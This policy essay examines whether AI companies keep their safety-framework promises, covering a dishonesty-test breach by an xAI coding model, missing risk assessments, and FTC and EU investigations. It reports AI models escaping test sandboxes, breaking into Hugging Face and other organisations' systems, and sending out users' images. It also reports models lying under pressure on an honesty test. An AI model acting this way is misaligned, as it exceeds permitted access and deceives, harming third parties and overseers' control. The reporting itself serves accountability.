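(77.1 − 31.1) ÷ (84.6 − 31.1) = 46.0 ÷ 53.5 ≈ 86 percent

Before anyone outside Google knew this, Noam Brown of OpenAI had defended the release by arguing that a model's ability depends on how much computing power people use on each question. He said that anyone willing to pay could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered, so companies should test each model at a high level of spending from the start. This is a good argument about how to test models, but it doesn't excuse Google if the underlying model was new.

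In August 2025, Google gave an earlier version of Deep Think its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which included a review under the safety framework, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. But in November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described Deep Think as an "optional setting" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google used this description before the dispute, which makes it less likely that the spokesperson invented it as an excuse.

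The increase in performance was hard to call immaterial, and Google's first explanation was apparently wrong. Google may still have done the assessment, however. It says it ran tests, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is dated only "February 2026", so readers can't tell whether Google finished them before 12 February. Mowshowitz reports that the new model passed no warning levels that Gemini 3 Pro had not already passed, and that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro once Google allowed for its extra cost. Any lapse was therefore probably harmless, but users had to trust Google about that at the time.

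### Grok Code Fast 1

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) required models to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on the honesty test MASK before release. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief but explicitly contradicts it.

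This limit was lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. xAI also left itself an exception at the end of the framework, writing that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that would help trusted defenders more than attackers.

Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a model that writes software.

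Gallagher put this case under the heading "Ignoring the rules". She said loss of control is arguably a bigger danger with a coding agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions.

xAI had explained in the card that it designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The result therefore did "not currently pose serious concerns". But xAI had also written that the model could serve as a general-purpose chatbot, and gave this as its reason for running the test. It mentioned neither its limit nor the exception.

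An outsider can settle nearly all of this case because the limit and the score both come from xAI. xAI released the model even though it failed the condition for release. The exception for models whose benefits outweigh their risks might have covered the release, but xAI did not make that argument. xAI could fairly say that it tested the model without the coding tools it was built to use, so the score may not reflect how the model behaves in normal use. However, the framework did not limit the rule to chatbots.

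Breaking this rule may not have made the model much more dangerous. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post from September 2025, argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". The promise was easy to check because it depended on a single number, but a company could keep it and still have a model that is unsafe to release.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

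OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to give each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini reported that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. Their system cards had no sections matching the four dangers either.

The Midas Project counted at least three violations of California's SB 53. It emphasized the missing assessments of loss of control, a danger OpenAI had recently been warning the public about.

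OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra, as the "foundation" of its approach, and said the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. The two documents overlap only in part, although OpenAI's response implies that its work under the first covered what the second called for. The table compares the four dangers with the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

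| Danger that needs a risk tier | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with thresholds and safeguards |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological tracked; radiological and nuclear only a subject for research |
| Harmful manipulation | None, because OpenAI had decided to handle persuasion elsewhere |
| Loss of control | Not tracked as such; research on autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards |

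In a post on Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI said that it monitored every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing, for misalignment and risky actions. These monitors can trigger a security response that interrupts the model, which is a clear improvement on the after-the-fact monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex. But having a safeguard against loss of control does not establish how likely loss of control is or which tier the model belongs in.

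The public system cards don't include the tiers, but only OpenAI knows whether it assigned them privately. Forlini describes a promise to assess the models and assign tiers, which a company could do without telling anyone, though the Midas Project says OpenAI had committed to publishing the assessments. SB 53 makes secrecy harder to defend because it requires a summary of risk assessments with each new model, and that summary must cover loss of control. OpenAI would have to show that its Preparedness evaluations already count as that summary, which is easier for cyberattacks than for loss of control.

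### Who decides what a promise means

In each case, the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and held most of the evidence about whether it had complied. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. Google's own tests determine whether it must do a new assessment. xAI said it would review its own compliance.

The public can rely only on the wording of a safety framework, even though the company may be sincere about what it meant. The people who drafted OpenAI's table presumably know what they had in mind, and an outsider can't prove them wrong. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute over a safety framework's meaning before the company releases the model.

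An auditor with access to internal records would have helped with three of the four cases. It could have examined OpenAI's evidence on autonomy, checked the dates of Google's tests and asked whether Astra's risk tiers existed. The fourth case didn't need an auditor, because it only required comparing 71.9 percent with 50 percent.

Gallagher thinks auditing would not be enough while companies write their own rules. She prefers the US system for company accounts, where a specialist nonprofit sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, the government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

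The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that legislators should not prescribe standards, because AI is changing too fast for them to know which are best. Gallagher partly agrees, so she wants technical experts from outside the companies to write the standards. The xAI case supports Ball's caution. A law that set a dishonesty limit on MASK would have been easy to enforce, but it might have made companies work on improving a score that is a poor measure of catastrophic risk.

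### What breach reports leave out

Gallagher concludes that safety commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. Four cases can show that this sometimes happens, or appears to, but not how often. The Midas Project's Watchtower website tracks changes to safety policies and violations of them, but not cases where a company complies, such as by running a test on time.

OpenAI says it kept some of its promises even in the GPT-5.3-Codex release. The High rating also required protection against misuse, and OpenAI said it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, restricted risky accounts and paid outsiders to look for weaknesses. Those testers spent 3,526 hours and found six methods that consistently got past one layer of the defences. The protection was imperfect, but OpenAI could not fairly be accused of ignoring the requirement. A list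 of breaches would leave out these measures and include only the dispute over misalignment.

For xAI's honesty rule, it is possible to make a rough start on a proper count, because published scores exist for at least two later models. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model a dishonesty rate of 47 percent with reasoning switched on and 63 percent with it off. Gallagher gives 49 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking. (She calls this an honesty rate, but she also says it was just inside the limit, so she must mean dishonesty.)

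| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |

xAI failed its own condition with one of these three models, or with two if the rule applied to every way of running a model. The framework didn't say whether it did. Three models are too few to estimate a rate, but the table is more informative than the single breach because it includes the times when xAI passed.

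Breach reports can make companies look better than they are. A watchdog would not have learned of the alleged breach involving Grok Code Fast 1 if xAI had not published the model's score, and watchdogs can't detect broken promises at a company that publishes almost nothing. The number of known breaches therefore depends on how many promises a company breaks and how much it discloses.

To measure how often companies keep their promises, researchers would need to list every checkable clause before looking at the outcomes, then apply each clause to every release it covers. They would record each result as kept, broken or impossible to tell. The last group would probably be large, but its size would be useful to know.

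### Whether detailed promises attract accusations

A watchdog can accuse a company of breaking a specific safety commitment, such as a limit on dishonesty, only if the company has made that commitment. According to METR, 20 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by December 2025, and 12 developers had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A company that promised a framework but has not published one has still broken that promise.

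A company that makes more promises has more chances to break one. Suppose one company keeps 48 of its 50 checkable promises, while another keeps one of two. A watchdog would find two breaches at the first company and one at the second, although the first is far more reliable.

Calvin raised this problem during the dispute over Deep Think, when Google had published nothing about the update's safety. He warned that companies will have a reason to disclose less if critics go after the ones that report risks and ignore the ones that report nothing. In the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI's critics drew on the company's own admissions that its monitoring was inadequate and that it had no robust test of autonomy. OpenAI did not need to state either so plainly. Mowshowitz thought people should praise Anthropic and OpenAI for disclosing more than Google did, even where they fell short.

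Companies that say little do get criticised, though. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, in apparent violation of its promises to governments. That August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the eventual card was minimal. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

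In July 2025, before it had published a full safety framework, xAI also drew criticism for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) contrasted the release with the company's Seoul commitments and Elon Musk's long record of calling AI an existential threat. Musk's warnings made the missing report harder to excuse, though they did not prove that xAI had broken a particular rule.

A month later, xAI published its framework and its first model card. Within days, critics who could previously say only that xAI had disclosed too little could say that it had set a limit of 50 percent and released a model at 71.9 percent.

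This sequence suggests that detailed promises attract more specific accusations, though not necessarily more criticism overall. Nobody appears to have counted the accusations against every developer. A simple count would be misleading because companies with detailed frameworks also tend to be large, release models often and get more press attention. A fair comparison would have to account for the number of releases and promises.

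Watchdogs can make it less attractive for AI developers to promise nothing if they report missing commitments alongside breaches, as the Midas Project did in its Seoul tracker. If its reports on broken clauses also named the developers that had no such clause, readers would be less likely to mistake a lack of commitments for compliance.

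## Regulators' use of company safety statements

A watchdog that suspects a company of breaking a safety promise can ask for an explanation, but the company doesn't have to give one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can order the company to hand over documents and its executives to testify. It doesn't need an AI law for this, because US law has long banned deceptive business practices. In 2026 the FTC used these powers on Anthropic and OpenAI, and European officials questioned both companies under the EU's AI Act.

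### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a policy statement that lists three conditions for deception:

1. The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead people.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The matter is "material", which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

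The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material.

Parts of the FTC's standard would help critics of AI companies. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own safety rule "ambiguous". That defence has some force against a watchdog, but it would be weak against the FTC if customers had relied on the rule. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim either.

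Other parts of the FTC's test would help companies. The agency generally ignores boasts that ordinary people don't take seriously, so it would probably ignore a slogan about caring deeply for safety. It also rarely acts on honest opinions if people understand whose opinions they are and how far to trust them. An executive's forecast that AI could cause human extinction is such an opinion.

Such a forecast could still give the FTC evidence of what the company knew. The FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary customer would need the missing information. If a company left a danger out of its marketing, its executives' public warnings about that danger would make it hard for the company to claim it didn't know. If the company had always denied the danger, investigators would have to look for evidence of that knowledge in its internal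 files.

### Applying the test to xAI's honesty limit

xAI's promise about honesty makes a good exercise, because the promise and the result are both public. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, despite its own limit of 50 percent.

A customer who had read xAI's framework would have expected any new model to pass. xAI could answer that it had allowed an exception for releases whose benefits outweighed the risks, and that it had published the failing score. But the FTC looks at the overall impression a company gives, and the exception came at the end of the framework and the score was in another document.

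xAI might do better on the second condition. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. Most people who choose a coding model are programmers, who are better able than most customers to find and understand a model card.

Materiality would probably be the hardest condition to meet. The FTC would start with a presumption that the promise was material, since it was explicit and concerned safety. xAI could try to rebut this by showing that hardly anyone chose a coding model because of a test score promised in a risk policy. The FTC might then need a survey or testimony from customers. I think its case would be arguable but not strong.

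Safety frameworks fit awkwardly into consumer law because they mostly aim to protect people who never bought the product. A statement made to win a sale would be easier to challenge. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, gives the example of a sales presentation that tells a business its AI agents will run in contained environments. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis before making an objective claim like this, so a company that had never tested the containment could face FTC action even if nothing had escaped.

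### The July 2026 incidents

Containment failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic told Claude it was working in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Both companies had reduced or removed their usual safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what happened.

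In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. The incident affected a small share of ChatGPT users, but it is more clearly connected to consumer protection than the break-in at Hugging Face because the images belonged to OpenAI's own customers.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Officials say it began before OpenAI's July disclosure about Hugging Face, so the disclosure did not prompt it. The New York Post broke the story, according to Brinsa, and the FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September. A day earlier, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

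On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and details of privacy policies. Investigators can use these to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time. The Midas Project makes a similar comparison but has to rely on what companies publish.

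The FTC also planned to question other organisations, including METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published a report on it.

On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors the same day, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies.

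In response, Anthropic told investors in the securities filing for its share sale that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. In *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, Almazora (2026) noted that the filing also covers the company's possible liability for what its agents do and the models that escaped from testing.

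Anthropic also told investors that its position on AI safety might attract "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. The evidence for that is thin, since OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena and nobody outside the FTC knows how many people at other companies must testify. But the worry is plausible, because the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's task force on AI. If officials chose their targets for political reasons, they could punish a company for its warnings rather than for breaking its promises.

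By early October, the FTC had not said whether it was considering a case of deception, unfairness or both. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. Speculative harm does not count, so the FTC could build a case on leaked images much more easily than on the risk of extinction, even if executives mention that risk often.

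### The European inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models. It has been able to compel answers and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, it had about 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

OpenAI and Anthropic at first gave the AI Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. Officials judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must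 remain under human direction’* that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The cases could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

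European officials can ask whether a company assessed and reduced the risks of its models, as the AI Act requires, without having to show that anyone was misled. They can use the company's own statements as evidence of which risks it had recognised. A company that follows the EU's code of practice must also send the AI Office its full safety framework, so officials may be able to check its conduct against promises that outside watchdogs have never seen.

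The possible fines are large. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If it earned that much in every quarter of a year, the maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover would be

$16.8 billion × 4 × 0.03 ≈ $2 billion

The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act applies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

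Whether the exemption applies could depend on which models escaped, because it covers work done before a model goes on the market. The models in the Hugging Face incident included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had offered a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If the version that escaped was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the exemption covered the test.

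### Complaints to the states

State officials can also use a company's safety claims against it. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They alleged that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The suit concerns ordinary use of ChatGPT rather than catastrophic risk.

SB 53 gives watchdogs a more direct but narrow route for complaints about safety frameworks. The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI can lead to a penalty under the law only if California's Attorney General pursues them. Prosecutors can investigate a complaint without announcing it, so a watchdog may go a long time without knowing whether they are doing so.

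### The cost to candour

Investigators can quote what companies publish about their own failures. Anthropic described the faulty setup behind its three incidents, and OpenAI admitted before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. A cautious lawyer might have advised both companies to say less. The economic model in which companies go silent to avoid punishment predicts that some will follow such advice.

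Companies would probably keep issuing general warnings. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both published new ones on 30 November, more than six weeks after the subpoenas, and opinions about the future carry little risk under the FTC's test. Companies have more reason to withhold the specific facts that watchdogs depend on, such as a failed test, a near miss or a known weakness in a safeguard. A company could keep warning about AI while publishing less and less information that anyone could check.

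In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review of its incidents in which METR, an outside evaluator, would see all the transcripts. Companies may be less willing to open their records to evaluators if they expect the FTC to ask for the evaluators' files.

Governments can respond by making disclosure compulsory, so that companies can't protect themselves by staying silent and candid companies no longer stand out from competitors that would have kept quiet. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay. In October the Super Intelligence Force announced that companies throughout the industry must immediately report incidents and fix them.

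These rules work only if companies recognise an incident as reportable. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but did not report a May incident in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library. Independent security researchers revealed the May incident in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. They alleged the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

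The Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may have been within its rights. But officials could hardly have questioned that judgement if the researchers had not found the incident, which is why a reporting law needs outsiders who can spot what companies leave out of their reports.

Compulsory disclosure can also be bland. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its securities filing and played down the danger "quite a lot", to sound as normal as possible. Regulators can require a company to list its risks, but they can't easily make it describe them as frankly as Amodei does in his essays.

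It would help if regulators treated a company that promptly reported a failure more leniently than one that hid it. They could also keep the most sensitive details confidential, as California does with incident reports. Companies would then have less reason to hide failures from the state, but watchdogs would learn less about those failures.

### Independent audits

An auditor could ease this conflict by examining confidential records and publishing only a judgement. The public would then not have to rely on the company's word, and the company could keep its security arrangements secret.

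Miles Brundage, a policy researcher and adviser at OpenAI for seven years, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent safety audits of AI companies. He said companies "kind of write their own rules" in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). AVERI is a think tank that works on standards and policy and does not plan to conduct audits itself. At its launch, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

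Brundage and more than 30 other researchers proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how far the public can rely on an audit. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations companies already commission. Level 4 would be rigorous enough for governments to rely on when checking compliance with a treaty. The scale would make it harder for a company to call a few days of outside testing an independent audit.

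Brundage hoped that companies would have reasons to accept audits even if no law required them:

- Businesses that buy AI models might insist on an audit before relying on them.
- Insurers might refuse to cover a developer, or a company that depends on its models, without one.
- Investors might want to know what risks they were taking on. If a developer sold shares to the public, skipped audits and then suffered a disaster, its shareholders might sue.

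One of AVERI's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, is a specialist insurer that is writing standards for AI and would need someone to check compliance with them. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to want a strict auditor. But it would care mostly about losses it had agreed to cover, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI executives describe.

Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, rather than wait for customers and insurers to demand them. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

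A yearly audit may be too slow to influence a particular release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an auditor who visited once a year could easily report on a model the company had already replaced. The audit could still show whether the company had followed its own procedures, which would discourage it from skipping them next time. To stop an unsafe release, auditors would need access before the launch, and someone would need the authority to act on their findings.

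There may also be too few auditors. The work requires technical skill and knowledge of how organisations are run, and AI companies often make lucrative offers to the few people who have both. Brundage suggests building teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities, so that no single person has to know everything.

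## Whether the warnings are sincere or serve the companies

An auditor can check whether a company ran a safety test without knowing what its executives believe, but many critics care about those beliefs because they suspect that executives warn of catastrophe to benefit their companies. Some say the warnings advertise the product. Others say they help the company get a say in regulation, distract people from harms AI already causes, or make the company look responsible. Critics often treat these charges as one, but evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

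### What the critics claim

Critics have called the warnings marketing since at least the first big wave of them. In March 2023, the week that Elon Musk and hundreds of researchers called for a pause in AI development, the Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023) argued that the startups selling AI wanted people to fear it. Quanta Magazine (2026) gave the example of GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI told an alarming story about the model but left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The article called such scary disclosures "the best advertising money can't buy". To support the charge, a critic would have to show that a company overstated what its model could do, or that the fear brought in customers or investors.

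Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has been one of the most vocal in accusing AI companies of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to suit themselves. By the end of 2024, the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had also accused the companies of stoking fear for their own ends. David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, mocked Anthropic for warning of the end of humanity and racing ahead anyway. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote, as Outlook Business reported. The best evidence for testing this charge would be what a company privately asks legislators for, and which companies would bear the costs of the rules it wants.

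Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, says the warnings are a distraction. According to *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), from the university's Tech Policy Lab, she thinks the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that such warnings distract the public.

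The mildest charge is that the warnings serve to make the companies look responsible. Fortune (2026) observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to appear more attuned to safety, without slowing down so much that they lost customers. To support the charge, a critic would need to show that a company's reputation had improved more than its conduct.

People who distrust the warnings may want opposite things from government. Bender wants attention to present harms, while Vance has said that the AI future won't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A watchdog that calls the warnings a stunt may therefore end up helping people who want less regulation of any kind.

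### What the companies' language shows

Three studies have examined how AI companies talk about danger. None of them systematically compares the companies' words with their conduct.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, closely compared two essays from autumn 2024. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about ten times that. Despite the difference in style, Barkett found the same four moves in both:

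- The writer claims to be above hype and then engages in it. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to forecast the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- The writer makes AI seem inevitable. Altman presents it as the next age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, rather than as the result of decisions by companies and investors.
- The writer concedes a risk but draws nothing from it. Altman mentions "extremely high-stakes challenges" and then says that the upside is too great to pass up.
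- The writer makes the company seem indispensable without promoting it. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue, yet both describe a future that depends on companies like the author's.

Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith. He thinks leaders in their position feel drawn to this way of writing because it makes their authority over the technology seem natural. That would help explain why the two rivals ended up sounding alike despite having good reasons not to.

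The study is more useful for identifying these moves than for showing how common they are. Barkett read only two texts and did not study how readers reacted. Both essays are mainly about AI's benefits, so the risks naturally get less space. Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which dwells on the dangers, would be a harder test.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and tracked each concept by year.

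| Concept | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Responsible | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

In 2024 OpenAI used words for safety about 98 times as often as words for ethics. Only 16 of the 424 articles mentioned ethics, and the one that mentioned it most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

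Wilfley and colleagues see this as "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to improve a company's reputation rather than to restrain its conduct. They argue that a focus on safety favours technical staff and leaves out affected communities and social scientists. The counts show a change in vocabulary, but they are weak evidence for the distraction charge. They are totals, so they would rise if OpenAI published more overall. "Safety" also covers present harms such as the sexual exploitation of children, the subject of one of the articles. To test the charge, the researchers would have to separate catastrophic risks from everyday ones and compare how much OpenAI wrote about each.

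Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, ask what AI companies mean by "safety". They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They compare the companies' frameworks with older safety engineering, mainly in nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought engineers should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

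By contrast, AI companies set their own risk thresholds, usually without giving a probability of harm. Khlaaf and West also object to how the companies use the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers may, for instance, have to show that a protective system fails no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Google DeepMind instead used a safety case to set a target for its safeguards, and other developers have promised to show that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism" and fear it will let unreliable AI into weapons and other military systems.

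Khlaaf and West's comparison of definitions is convincing, and people who fear extinction have made the same complaint. Stuart Russell, for example, demands exactly this kind of number, a risk limit of one in a hundred million. Khlaaf and West are less persuasive when they treat the dangers themselves as speculative, which is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They also blame talk of existential risk for speeding up military use of AI, though many people who give such warnings want to slow AI down.

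### Signs that the fears are real

David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, told the Canadian parliament's ethics committee that it was "demonstrably false" that the idea of extinction was a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had worried about it for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (openparliament.ca). He said executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and that some wanted "tons of money". But he thought they were mostly frightened of what they were building, and wanted someone to defuse a race they didn't believe anyone could stop.

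Krueger is defending a statement he helped create, but the history supports his view. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI model to sell at the time. This shows that the companies did not invent the fear, though they can still make use of it.

Most of the technology industry has also not used fear of AI to sell it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI becoming as capable as people. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value grew about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so Huang would have had as much reason as anyone to spread fear of AI if it increased sales.

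But the companies have different incentives. Nvidia can sell chips whether or not investors expect AI to transform the world soon, and it would lose business if governments restricted chip sales. A young company that needs billions of dollars to build a model has more reason to persuade people that the model will be extraordinarily powerful. Huang's calm is therefore good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but little evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

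The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic sounded more cheerful as their companies grew. Shortly before his brief removal from OpenAI in November 2023, Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and he left extinction out of his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, partly to counter his reputation as a pessimist. Some defenders take this change as proof that warnings are bad for business. It fits equally well with the cynical view that the executives used fear to raise money and stopped when their warnings threatened to bring regulation.

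Both men resumed their warnings in 2026, which neither account predicted. Semafor noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had each filed to sell shares to the public and called for a possible slowdown at about the same time. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic at New York University, told Outlook Business that Anthropic's call was a rhetorical play ahead of its share sale. The timing fits his explanation, but the companies may also have been responding to that year's alarming incidents. And Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down the danger in the securities filing itself, which was its best opportunity to excite investors with talk of catastrophe.

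### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software, with up to $100 million in free use. This is a good test of the charge that such warnings are marketing, because outsiders could eventually check Anthropic's claim.

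At first, outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. In Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, one sceptic complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate, and was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The UK government's AI Security Institute did get access. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found the model more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

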